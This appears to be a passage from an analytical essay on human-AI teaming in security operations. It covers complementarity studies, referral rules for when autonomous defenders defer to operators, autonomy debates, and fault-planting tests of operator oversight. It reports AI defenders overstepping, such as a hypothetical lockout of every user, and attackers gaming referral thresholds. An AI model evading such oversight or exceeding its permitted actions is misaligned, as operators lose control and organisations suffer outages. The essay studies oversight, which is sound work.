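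Many results that sound like complementarity are only comparisons with unaided humans. In Bono's phishing trial, the published rates imply that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts judged about 83% of emails correctly, compared with 68% for the controls. But the agent's own verdicts, including the planted errors, were 92% correct. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour hacking competition in which about 73% of AI-assisted teams finished a challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled to begin with. NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition experiment, which Blakely and colleagues describe, also compared teams with and without the software.

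*Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared all-human, mixed human-AI and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency response. The mixed teams outscored the all-human teams, but the all-AI teams scored highest.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than humans alone but scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of their two members working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and teams did better when creating content. Teams tended to beat their stronger member when that was the human and to fall short when it was the AI, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

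Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so their AI was much weaker than today's. That gives little reason to expect better results in triage, a decision task in which the software has since improved. An average over many fields also can't show what happens in a particular SOC, where operators may know things about the network that the software doesn't.

### A game that people and programs can both play

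To compare a team with its members, researchers need a task that a person, a program and the two together can all perform. The Interactive Defense Game nearly meets this requirement. Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024), in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, explain that it adds a web interface to CybORG, the simulator used to train autonomous defenders, and adapts a scenario from the CAGE Challenges. People and programs can therefore defend the same network against the same attackers.

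The network has seven machines in three groups, and the attacker tries to reach the server that runs a factory. Each turn, the defender can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove an intruder from it or restore it from a backup. The defender loses points for every machine the attacker gains full control of. There are two scripted attackers: Beeline, which starts with the route to the server and follows it directly, and Meander, which takes over every machine in a group before moving on.

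In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) randomly assigned 120 online workers to face one of these attackers for seven games of 25 turns. Only 12 had both a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operations and security.

| Average per game | Against Beeline | Against Meander |
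|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points a passive defender could lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the factory server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Turns needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Participants lost significantly more points to Beeline (p = 0.004), but Beeline can also do more damage. As a share of the maximum loss, their losses to the two attackers were almost identical, at 35.1% and 34.8%. This comparison needs the passive defender's score, because raw points alone would make participants' defence against Beeline look worse. Participants improved more with practice against Beeline, whose direct route they learned to anticipate.

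Du and colleagues had a program play the same scenario alone. The program imitates human memory. It stores each situation with the action it took and the result, and estimates the value of an action from the results it can recall:

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a remembered result and pᵢ is the probability of recalling it, which is higher for recent events. Suppose restoring a server has led to losses of 1, 1 and, most recently, 10 points, with recall probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimated value of restoring is −4.6, so the program waits if waiting has an estimated value of −4.

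The program's losses, like people's, fell more against Beeline than against Meander, although people learned more efficiently. People played seven games, while each of the 40 simulated defenders played 2,000. The program's solo score therefore depends on how much practice the researcher allows it, so a test of complementarity should use the version that the SOC would deploy. Similar average losses don't establish that the program makes the same decisions as a person. If it did, the two would make the same mistakes and couldn't correct each other.

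In *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* (2025), Du, Prébot and colleagues then paired participants with one of three programs to defend a network. One program was memory-based, one followed rules of thumb, and one acted at random. Teams with the memory-based program did best and teams with the random one did worst. Participants rated the memory-based and rule-based programs as more trustworthy than the random one. The memory-based program adapted better to the person's way of playing but was less predictable than the rule-based one.

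The experiment is good evidence that the choice of partner matters. But ranking the partners doesn't test complementarity, because the best of the three teams could still do worse than its program would alone. The preference for trustworthy partners also needs careful interpretation. DDMLab (2025), the annual review of the Carnegie Mellon laboratory behind this research, describes separate experiments with a collaborative game in which people valued being able to control and predict their AI partner. A SOC might reasonably want control and predictability, but neither shows that the team defends the network better.

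### Forty rounds on an attack graph

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) used a simpler game to compare people with automated defenders over time. A cloud network has six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. In every round, the defender protects one node while an attacking program targets one. The attacker takes the targeted node's data only if it is unprotected. The score is the share of all data that stays safe.

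Eighty online workers from software and IT services each played 40 rounds. Half saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw a forecast, which showed probabilities calculated from a model of the attacker's behaviour on the links between nodes. Two automated defenders played the same game, one that used the forecast in its calculations and one that didn't. No human and machine chose nodes together, so the people with the forecast are the closest to a human-machine team.

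Even the lowest possible score is high because a defender can lose at most one node per round. If the nodes hold 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 units of data, losing the largest still leaves 25 of 35 units, or 71%. If both players choose at random, about 86% of the data stays safe on average, whatever the node sizes, because the attacker takes its target five times in six and the average target holds a sixth of the data (1 − 5/36 = 86.1%).

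People averaged 85.9% with the forecast and 85.3% without it. They may have done better than random play would have, because an attacker that learns to target valuable nodes is harder to stop. In the example, a random defender would average only 76% against an attacker that always chose the largest node. A score in the mid-eighties is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how a random defender does against the same attacker.

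The ranking changed during the game:

| Rounds | Attacker's random moves | Ranking by average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | Both groups of people ahead of both programs |
| 11–20 | 32% | Both programs ahead, with the one that lacked the forecast first |
| 21–30 | 16% | Both groups of people ahead |
| 31–40 | 8% | People with the forecast, people without it, program with it, program without it |

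The attacker first tried nodes mostly at random, then gradually switched to those where it had succeeded. The automated defenders did the same, and were choosing at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds, when people outscored them. Aref and colleagues describe the 40-round average as dominated by rounds in which the attacker was largely random, but their own rates imply only about 12 random moves out of 40. The attacker's other early moves would also have been poorly informed, though.

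The stages therefore measure different things, and a single average combines them. People did better in the last stage, but that doesn't show they would beat a well-trained defender. These programs had only 40 rounds to learn, whereas Aref and colleagues trained them for 1,000 steps in separate simulations before evaluating them.

Aref and colleagues also report the gap between people and programs descriptively, without a statistical test. Each human average comes from 40 people, who differ in skill and attention, while each program's average comes from 40 runs of the same program with different random numbers. More runs would make that program's score more precise but give no information about other programs. Whether a player was human or automated was not randomly assigned. The gaps were small, and the spreads overlapped at every stage.

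The two groups of people can be tested against each other. The forecast group scored 0.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.9 (p = 0.33). With 40 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about d = 0.63, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation between people. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

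n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect reliably takes about 40 people per group for d = 0.63 and 174 for d = 0.3. The observed difference was about 0.22, which would take roughly 320. People without the forecast lost 14.7% of the data on average. Relative to that average, the confidence interval runs from the forecast cutting losses by about an eighth to increasing them slightly. Workers also chose which version to play by accepting one of two job listings, so the groups may have differed from the start.

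People with the forecast finished sooner, in a median of 255 seconds instead of 342. They may have used it to narrow down their options, or they may have followed it without thinking. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this by occasionally showing a wrong forecast, since people who simply follow the forecast should then do worse. Planting errors in triage advice works the same way.

### An AI planner at Locked Shields

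Games with six or seven machines leave out the planning that a large defence requires. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* tested AI on this planning, using NATO's Locked Shields 2025 exercise. Before the exercise, each of the 17 defending ("blue") teams had to decide what to protect and how to organise its people.

The researchers built five versions of an AI planner, from a simple prompt to one with hand-picked background material and a tool that tested the plan in a war game. They ran each version on three language models. Each of the 15 combinations produced three plans, and the researchers kept the most complete and coherent one. Three experts who had led national teams at Locked Shields scored each selected plan from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was executable and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable.

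The best version, run on GPT-5, scored 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for being executable, and all three experts gave its priorities full marks. It included the hand-picked background but not the war game. The war game made the plan worse by drawing the planner into partly invented technical details until it lost the full list of systems to protect. Every other version also invented systems or left some out.

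Staffing was the planners' main weakness. On average, they proposed teams 85% smaller than those at the exercise, and over 93% of their plans had a flat structure, while more than 81% of the real teams had several layers of command. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes. The high-performing human teams were also smaller than average, but only by 23%.

The experts couldn't score the human teams' plans because they weren't available. The researchers reconstructed the teams' main decisions from reports written after the exercise, when the teams already knew how it had gone. The AI's score of 7 therefore doesn't show whether it planned better or worse than the 17 teams. Keeping the best of its three attempts also makes the AI look better than it would in practice, unless a SOC had someone to make the same selection.

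The study concludes that AI can greatly speed up planning and that people still need to check its plans. The errors the experts found support the need for checking, but the study reports no planning times and tested no plans written jointly by a human and an AI. A fairer comparison would have the same experts rate human plans, AI plans and AI drafts revised by people, without knowing which was which, and would record the hours spent producing each. The experts would still be judging the plans on paper, so only an exercise could show how well they work.

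### Measuring the teamwork itself

When a team does worse than its better member, researchers need to know where the work went wrong, and one place to look is communication. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes experiments with a simulated drone crew of a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator, in which a program took one of the roles. The researchers distinguished information that members "pushed" to others unasked from information they "pulled" from others by asking. Effective crews push more than they pull, because their members anticipate what others need.

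Crews with the program volunteered less information but performed as well as all-novice crews, though worse than crews that included an expert. In another experiment with the same task, programs were slower to respond to changes, and crews with a program processed targets more slowly than all-human crews.

An autonomous defender in a SOC pushes information when it reports that it has isolated the finance laptop without waiting for the operator to ask why the laptop is offline. But simply counting such messages would reward software that sent hundreds of useless ones. Evaluators can get a better measure by listing in advance the facts the operator needs at each point in a scripted attack, then recording what share arrived in time. The same test should cover what the operator tells the software, such as notice of planned maintenance.

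Shared understanding is harder to measure because people's impressions of it can be misleading. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, members of mixed teams rated their team's shared thinking 58% lower than members of all-human teams did, even though the mixed teams scored higher. An operator's rating can reveal frustration with the software, but it shouldn't be used to measure performance. A more direct test is to freeze the simulation and ask operators what the software has just done and what it will do next.

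An operator who can predict when the software tends to fail can overrule it in those cases. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* separated predictability from reliability in a game about shooting down missiles. A program helped players to aim, and the researchers varied both how accurate it was and whether its errors were consistent or random. Players could override it at any time. Predictable errors improved trust and performance. Players also played without help and with a flawless program, which gives a human-alone score and an upper limit. A test of complementarity would also need each faulty program's score when playing alone.

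Researchers can measure recovery from a partner's error by having the software wrongly isolate the payroll server, then recording how long the operator takes to notice, how long the repair takes and how much harm occurs meanwhile. Operators make errors too, so researchers should run the same test on the software, for example by having an operator reconnect an infected laptop.

The next few decisions also matter, because people may overreact to a failure. In the game by Aref and colleagues, people who had just failed to stop an attack chose the same node again only 13% of the time with the forecast and 8% without it. Choosing at random would have given 17%. After a success, they repeated their choice 36% of the time with the forecast and 27% without it. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. Aref and colleagues suggest that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains, but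 acknowledge that a habit of repeating what worked would produce the same pattern. Either way, an attacker who noticed that people switch after a failure could return to the node the defender had just abandoned.

Parakh and Feigh (2026) also found that people adjusted their behaviour differently after gains than after losses in a game with several AI agents and delayed results. Delay makes it harder to tell which agent was responsible. If one of three agents misses an intrusion that is discovered an hour later, the operator may lose confidence in all three or blame the wrong one. Researchers can have one agent make a planned error and check whether the operator becomes more careful with that agent alone.

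The division of work affects how well the team performs. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulation in which one person controlled four vehicles and was overloaded for most of the mission, particularly when communication was needed. It also cites studies in which operators took more manual control when their automated partners were less reliable, which added to their workload, and neglected to monitor those partners when busy with something else. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites research in which the highest level of autonomy didn't necessarily produce the best team performance.

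A log of who did what can show which work the operator and the software duplicated and which work they both missed. For example, both may investigate the finance laptop while neither checks the file server.

Sometimes a better division of work is enough to produce complementarity. Suppose that 60 of 100 alerts concern phishing, where the software is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%. The other 40 concern unusual traffic on the organisation's own network, where the software is right 70% of the time and the operator 90%. The software alone gets 85 right and the operator alone gets 84. If each handles only the alerts that they are better at, the team gets 57 + 36 = 93, so C is +8, and the operator doesn't have to judge any of the software's advice. Researchers should test such a split on new alerts, because a division chosen to fit past results will look better on those results than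 it does in use.

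## Deciding when a human should intervene

Each type of alert includes easy and hard cases, so giving phishing to the software and unusual network traffic to the operator is a crude way to divide the work. A security operations centre can also decide case by case which alerts the software should refer to an operator before acting. The right choice depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm each mistake would do and how reliable the operator is at that moment.

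### A referral rule

Suppose the finance laptop starts encrypting files on a server that the whole department uses. The software estimates a probability p that the attack is real. It can do nothing, isolate the server at once, or refer the case to an operator and wait for an answer. The expected losses are:

Do nothing: pC_b

Contain at once: (1 − p)C_o

Refer: p(dt + mC_b) + (1 − p)fC_o + r

C_b is the cost of a breach that nobody stops, and C_o is the cost of the outage if the software isolates a healthy server. A real attack does damage d per minute during the t minutes the operator spends reviewing the case. The operator dismisses a share m of real attacks (misses) and approves containment in a share f of harmless cases (false approvals). The review costs r.

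The costs in this example are invented and given in hundreds of pounds. A breach costs 500 and a needless outage 100. The review cost, r, is 1. A review takes ten minutes, during which a real attack causes 5 of damage a minute, so dt is 50. If a calm operator has m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, the expected loss from referral is 80p + 21. This is less than the loss from doing nothing (500p) when p is above 21/420, or 0.05, and less than the loss from containing at once (100 − 100p) when p is below 79/180, or about 0.44. The software should therefore refer cases between those two limits.

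If the same operator has m = 0.25 and f = 0.40 under stress, the loss from referral rises to 135p + 41 and the limits move to about 0.11 and 0.25.

| Probability of attack | Do nothing | Contain | Refer (calm) | Refer (stressed) | Best choice if calm | Best choice if stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 98 | 23 | 44 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 8% | 40 | 92 | 27 | 52 | Refer | Do nothing |
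| 20% | 100 | 80 | 37 | 68 | Refer | Refer |
| 30% | 150 | 70 | 45 | 82 | Refer | Contain |
| 60% | 300 | 40 | 69 | 122 | Contain | Contain |

At 8%, the stressed operator would approve so many needless outages that ignoring the alert would do less harm than referring it to them. At 30%, isolating the server immediately would do less harm than referral, because referral causes delay and the operator misses some attacks.

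For other costs and error rates, the limits are:

Lower limit = (fC_o + r) / [(1 − m)C_b − dt + fC_o]

Upper limit = [(1 − f)C_o − r] / [(1 − f)C_o + dt + mC_b]

(The rule charges a missed attack for both the delay and the full breach, which slightly exaggerates the cost of referral. Correcting this moves the limits in the example by less than 0.02.)

With the costs above, referral is never worthwhile if m + f exceeds about 0.89. For someone who guesses, m + f is 1, so an operator can be a little better than guessing and still not be worth waiting for. When the operator on duty is exhausted, referral to a rested colleague with the calm error rates would still be worthwhile, so the software need not decide everything.

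m and f should be measured on the kind of ambiguous cases the software would refer to an operator. An operator's average over all alerts will probably look too good, because that average includes easier cases. The test should also show operators whatever they would see at work, since analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed far more attacks when they could see that the agent had cleared them.

Mohsin and colleagues propose an autonomy formula that depends on how much operators trust the system, whereas this rule depends on how often operators are wrong. A stressed operator who distrusts the software would get more of the decisions under their formula but usually fewer under this rule.

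### What the rule leaves out

The ten-minute review assumes that the operator is free. If the server case first waits 55 minutes in a queue, the average in Kohgadai's survey, and damage continues at the same rate, dt rises from 50 to 325. A calm operator should then get only cases with p between about 0.14 and 0.17, and a stressed operator should get none. Each referral also makes the cases behind it wait longer, and r should include that delay. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) points to work by Lykouris and Weng on referral when human reviews interact through congestion and delayed feedback.

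Sometimes nobody answers a referral. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the rules for self-driving cars to autonomous defenders. One of their measures is the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, which they would estimate from records of how fast people acknowledge alerts and whether the override channel works. In the server example, suppose p is 30% and a calm operator answers within ten minutes only 60% of the time. If the software isolates the server when it gets no answer, the expected loss from referral is 61, less than the 70 for containing at once. If it does nothing instead, the expected loss is 87. A SOC therefore has to choose what the software does without an answer before it can decide whether to refer.

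The software's estimate of p may also be wrong. Suppose it estimates p at 50% for a group of cases, but only 30% of them are attacks. It will contain them at an expected loss of 70 each, when review by a calm operator would have reduced the expected loss to 45. Comparing the estimates with the outcomes would reveal the problem, but a SOC learns the outcome only for cases that somebody investigates, so it needs to investigate a random sample of the cases that the software dismissed or contained by itself.

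Attackers who learn the limits can keep an intrusion looking just harmless enough to stay below 5%, or create hundreds of cases slightly above it to fill the operator's queue. They can also fake an obvious attack on the payroll server so that the software takes the server offline. Referring a few low-probability cases to the operator at random makes it riskier to hide below 5%, and capping how many machines the software can isolate in an hour limits the damage from faked attacks.

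The rule also simplifies the problem by covering a single decision, although defenders can often wait for more evidence, act, and look again. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, treat defence as a series of such decisions, made without knowing for certain which machines the attacker controls. Their example is a tiny network with two targets, each behind one intermediate machine. The defender earns 10 points for every step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 when the attacker takes one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one intermediate machine and 50 for resetting the whole network.

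If one reset would certainly stop an attack, it is worthwhile once the chance of losing a target on the next step exceeds roughly 30/800, or 4%. False alarms make the problem much harder, because a string of them could hide a real intrusion. Some of the best plans covered over 100,000 states of belief about the four machines. Booker and Musman doubt that a hurried human could make such decisions well. They want people to set the point values in advance and software to work out the moves, partly because rushed human responses are sometimes worse than the attack. But the values they used were somewhat arbitrary, and the best plan for one set of values and one assumed attacker may be poor if either changes.

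A 1% chance of losing 10,000 also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 100, but an organisation might easily absorb a loss of 100 and go bankrupt from a loss of 10,000. For irreversible actions, such as wiping a machine with no backup, a SOC may reasonably insist on human approval even when acting at once has the lower expected loss.

Finally, choosing the cheapest action doesn't settle who answers for it. Kang and colleagues imagine a defender that has permission to cancel every login in an organisation. After maintenance, a server's clock drifts, so employees' one-time codes stop working. The defender mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks everyone out, and only then alerts a human. To organise the investigation afterwards, Kang and colleagues propose a score:

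L = α(action outside the permitted limits) + β(1 − P) + γ(required safeguard missing)

The bracketed conditions count as 1 if true and 0 if false, P is the probability that a human could have intervened in time, and the Greek letters are weights. A higher score puts more responsibility on the organisation that deployed the software, which keeps operators from being blamed for an action they had two seconds to stop. The weights are still a policy choice, and the lockout is a hypothetical case that illustrates the score but doesn't test it.

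### Signals that can trigger human involvement

The referral rule starts from the software's confidence, but a SOC can base its rule on other signals.

| Signal | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine confidence | Refer if the probability of an attack is between 5% and 44% | Operators never see the cases where the software is confidently wrong |
| Reversibility | Isolate a laptop without asking, but ask before wiping it | Undoing the action may fail or take too long |
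| Importance of the asset | Ask before isolating the payroll server | The delay falls where an attack may do most harm |
| Disagreement between models | Refer if two detectors give different verdicts | Similar detectors make the same mistakes |
| Operator state | Refer fewer cases late in a shift | The software decides more just when an attack overloads the team |
| Recent machine errors | Take back control after several mistakes | Somebody has to notice the mistakes |

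Because isolation can be reversed, the software can isolate the server first and ask the operator afterwards, which the original rule doesn't allow. Suppose ten minutes of needless isolation causes a loss of only 10, because the operator can quickly reconnect the server. With the calm operator's error rates, isolating first beats asking first when p is above about 0.14, and it beats containment without review up to about 0.58. For the stressed operator, isolating first is better than asking first at every probability where a review is worthwhile. The calculation assumes that isolation stops the attack completely and that operators make the same errors whether they review before or after the software acts. They might instead tend to leave the software's decision in place, which would raise f.

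An action counts as reversible only if the SOC can undo it in practice. Kang and colleagues would let software take reversible actions without approval, but only if there were a rehearsed way to undo each one within a time limit. If a rehearsal failed or took too long, the software would lose that permission until a later rehearsal succeeded within the limit.

They would also restrict the software by asset type, time, data sensitivity and response type. In their example, a company lets the software isolate test machines but requires two people to approve actions on production accounts and customer-facing services. The time restriction matters because the same activity can mean different things on different days. In another scenario, the software isolates an important server after detecting mass file-renaming that was part of an approved data migration. They recommend that the software only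 advise when it lacks up-to-date information about planned changes.

A server's importance is a weak reason by itself to refer cases to the operator. If C_b, C_o and dt are all ten times higher for a more valuable server, the calm operator's limits barely change, because the cost of waiting grows as much as the cost of a mistake. The limits depend on the balance between these costs. On payday, an outage of the payroll server might cost 400 instead of 100, while a breach still costs 500. The limits then move to about 0.17 and 0.76, so many more of the alarming cases should go to the operator.

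Disagreement between two detectors can be a simple way to find uncertain cases. Suppose 5% of cases are attacks, and each detector flags 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, the chance of an attack is about 94% when both flag a case, 9% when only one does and below 0.1% when neither does. With the costs above, the software should contain the first group, refer the second to a calm operator and dismiss the third. The operator would receive about a tenth of all cases. If the second detector copies the first, however, the chance of an attack when both flag a case is only 49%, so about half of the containments would affect harmless machines.

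Kang and colleagues recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Signs from two products that read the same log, or from two agents built on the same language model, may not be independent enough. A security operations centre can check this by planting test cases and counting how often both sources get the same case wrong.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) aims to adjust the limits for human intervention as operators tire. "Learning to defer" means training a program to decide which cases to hand to a human expert. Most such programs treat the expert as equally good all day. The paper's program counts how many cases the expert has already handled and learns to save the expert's effort for cases where it helps most. On four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, it was more accurate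 than four existing methods at every level of human involvement.

However, the experts were simulated and their fatigue was assumed. For the tissue slides, their accuracy peaked at 90 to 100% and then fell towards 60 to 70% within a session of at most 100 images. They didn't recover during a session, and their error rate didn't depend on the image's difficulty. The results show that adapting to fatigue helps if people tire in this way, which nobody has established for SOC operators. Measuring fatigue by the number of cases also gives a 20-second dismissal the same weight as an hour's investigation.

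An attacker can also exploit a rule based on operator state by flooding the queue, which wears out the operators and shifts more decisions to software the attacker may have learned to fool. It would be safer to call in another operator first and widen the software's authority only if nobody is available.

Errors by the software itself may be a reason to take back control. Yan and colleagues study AI agents whose errors cluster, for example because an agent reads the wrong file and bases its next steps on what it found there. They write the expected rate of errors as a background rate plus a contribution from each past error:

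λ(t) = μ + Σφ(t − s)

Here μ is the background error rate and φ is the extra risk from an error at time s, which fades over time. Suppose μ is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.4 to the rate, an increase that halves every hour. Just after two errors close together, the expected rate is 0.9 errors an hour. Three hours later, if there are no more errors, it is 0.2.

The evidence that errors cluster comes mainly from coding agents. In 78 recorded sessions with 52 errors, a model that took past errors into account predicted new ones better than a model that didn't, and a second set of agent tasks gave a similar result. The analysis was exploratory and the error labels were provisional. In simulations, using a program that learned when to switch control between human and AI worked better than leaving either in charge throughout.

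Handing over control also takes time and attention. If a SOC returns control to the software as soon as the risk drops below the level that triggered the intervention, it might have to take control back minutes later, so it should wait until the risk is clearly lower. Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly, which is often untrue in cyber defence. When software wrongly dismisses a quiet intrusion, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

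A SOC will probably want to combine several of these signals. It could require two people to approve any action that affects every account, let the software isolate ordinary laptops and have an operator review the decision afterwards, and use the expected-loss rule for servers. Operators would need to know which rule applies to which action, so a simple rule they remember may work better than a slightly more accurate one they forget.

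### How much autonomy to allow now

People with different responsibilities judge the costs in the referral rule differently. Leaders of the US Army worry most about delay. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 executives from companies such as Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has led to cyber attacks on Army networks, and the attacker uses AI to adapt the attacks continuously, faster than human defenders can respond.

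Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that after the wargame, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, asked how AI could help the Army reach a point where "we're not limited by human speed anymore". In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, he said that if AI only augments humans, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, asked whether humans should be less involved in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank's staff are working on a "risk continuum" to set out how much risk from AI agents the Army would accept in different situations.

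The referral rule supports part of this argument. If attacks do damage four times as fast, dt rises from 50 to 200. A calm operator should then get only cases between about 0.08 and 0.24, and a stressed operator none. But war can also make a needless outage more harmful, for instance by cutting off a network that troops are using. If C_o rises to 400 as well, the calm operator's range becomes about 0.25 to 0.56, which is wider than before and covers more of the alarming cases. Simply giving software more freedom in wartime would ignore the greater harm from needless outages.

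The exercise can't show that autonomous defence would have worked better. It was a seminar in which executives made suggestions and officials asked questions, with no detailed simulation of the attacks. Several of the companies also sell automated defences. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise produced no definitive answers. The Army plans to try some existing tools in two cyber defence units in pilots of 30 to 90 days, which could provide better evidence.

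Eubank distinguished organisational speed from human and machine speed. If a case spends 55 minutes in a queue and 10 minutes with an operator, most of the delay is organisational. Hiring staff, or having commanders approve certain responses in advance, might save more time than removing the operator.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives more weight to the harm that defenders can do to their own systems. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political.

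Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while defensive software often gets no such signal. If it isolates a server and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack or interrupted a backup job. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person must judge every action and take responsibility for it. He remarks that a defensive mistake that takes down the company's systems would look much like an attack to some boards.

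The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. None of these depends on the estimated probability of an attack. Isolating a laptop affects only that machine and is easy to undo. Cancelling every login affects every user and could stop the whole organisation from working, so automating it would remain risky even if the estimated probability of an attack were 99%. These criteria are useful for deciding which actions the software may take at all, before setting a probability-based rule for when it should take them.

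Chismon's claim that a human must weigh each action is too strong if taken literally, because Microsoft's attack disruption already acts without approval in some cases. His practical advice is more moderate. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is an unsolved problem. The NCSC is itself developing a national system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisions AI agents in this system finding weaknesses and defending against them, not necessarily with human intervention. The NCSC and the US Army therefore seem to want similar systems eventually, but they differ about how long defenders can safely wait, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026, but nobody had yet observed a comparable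 rise in attacks.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and two colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that both dangers come from a "control deficit", a growing gap between what AI agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. In the cycle they describe, operators don't trust agents because the agents are opaque, unreliable and open to manipulation. Organisations that lack trust delay using them, and without practical experience nobody can write sensible rules. Attackers adopt the same technology anyway, which puts defenders under pressure to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the faults.

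Defence is arguably harder to automate than attack, because a defender has to work continuously on a complicated network that it sees only partly and often late, while an attacker's agent can be useful if it completes one narrow task. Many defensive agents trained by reinforcement learning are also limited to a fixed set of observations and actions, which helps explain why they adapt badly to new networks. Developers also appear to be more cautious about defence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that defensive agents were considerably more likely than offensive ones to require human approval at some point.

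Dotterrer and colleagues describe oversight as a trade-off. If people verify every action, they lose the speed that made automation attractive, and if they verify too rarely, errors build up unnoticed. They are writing about offensive operations, but the trade-off applies equally to defence. They suggest that agents should flag decisions in which they have low confidence. That would help only if the agents' confidence is accurate, and an agent that an attacker has manipulated may be confidently wrong.

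Their account is an expert analysis based on three months of weekly discussions and a literature review, so it doesn't measure how strong each link in the cycle is. The link from distrust to missing experience looks weaker than they suggest, because some organisations in Kohgadai's survey already let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself. Experience with those actions can inform decisions about riskier ones if somebody records the results. A SOC could let software isolate ordinary laptops at night, have operators check every case the next morning, and use the error rate to decide whether to let the software isolate a server.

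## Testing whether operators intervene at the right moments

A referral rule covers only the cases that an autonomous defender hands to the operator. In all other cases the defender acts by itself, and the operator has to notice its mistakes and step in. Operators can go wrong by leaving a harmful action alone or by undoing a good one, so testers have to count both errors. They also have to find out what would have happened without the operator, because a network that survives an attack might have survived anyway.

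### Planting faults in the defender's actions

The test needs a practice network, a scripted attack and an automated defender that acts without approval while an operator watches and can intervene. At chosen moments, the researcher replaces the defender's action with a wrong one. Suppose the finance laptop really has ransomware, and the right response is to isolate it and disable the employee's account. The researcher could instead make the defender isolate the payroll server, disable every account in the department, or reconnect the laptop while the intruder still has access.

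In some tests, the automated defender should fail to act, because a missing action leaves nothing on the screen for the operator to object to. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* compared wrong advice with missing advice in a simulated process-control task. Participants completed several trials with a perfect aid before the researchers studied how they handled its first failure. This resembles supervising a defender that rarely fails. Each operator can experience a first failure only once, and so provides only one result. Researchers who want to compare a wrong action with a missing one therefore have to randomly assign half of the operators to each.

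Some of the defender's correct actions should look odd. Revell (2023) notes in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* that a defender may adopt strategies that are unexpected to users but not evidently wrong. In the example, the defender might leave the laptop connected for two minutes and protect the backup server first, because the attacker is about to reach it. If every strange action in the test were a fault, an operator could get full marks by stopping whatever looked strange. The researcher should run the scenario both ways beforehand to confirm that the odd action leads to less damage than the obvious one.

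Revell also warns evaluators not to confuse how well a defender performs with how well it explains its actions. If the operators can read explanations, the researcher could attach convincing ones to some of the faults and poor ones to some of the odd but correct actions. Operators who judge the action itself should still stop the faults and leave the correct actions alone.

For each intervention, the researcher should record the time, what was on the screen, what the operator did instead and the operator's reason in one sentence. The reason helps to distinguish an operator who spotted a fault from one who stops any action that affects the payroll server.

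### Replaying the attack without the intervention

To measure what an intervention changed, the researcher saves the complete state of the simulation just before it. The attack then runs twice from that point, once with the operator's action and once with the automated defender acting alone. If the first run ends with 30 points of damage and the second with 50, the intervention prevented 20 points.

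When a result depends partly on chance, such as whether a stolen password works, one pair of runs can mislead. The researcher should run each version perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. Comparing the original session with an average of reruns would be a mistake, because the original result also depended on luck.

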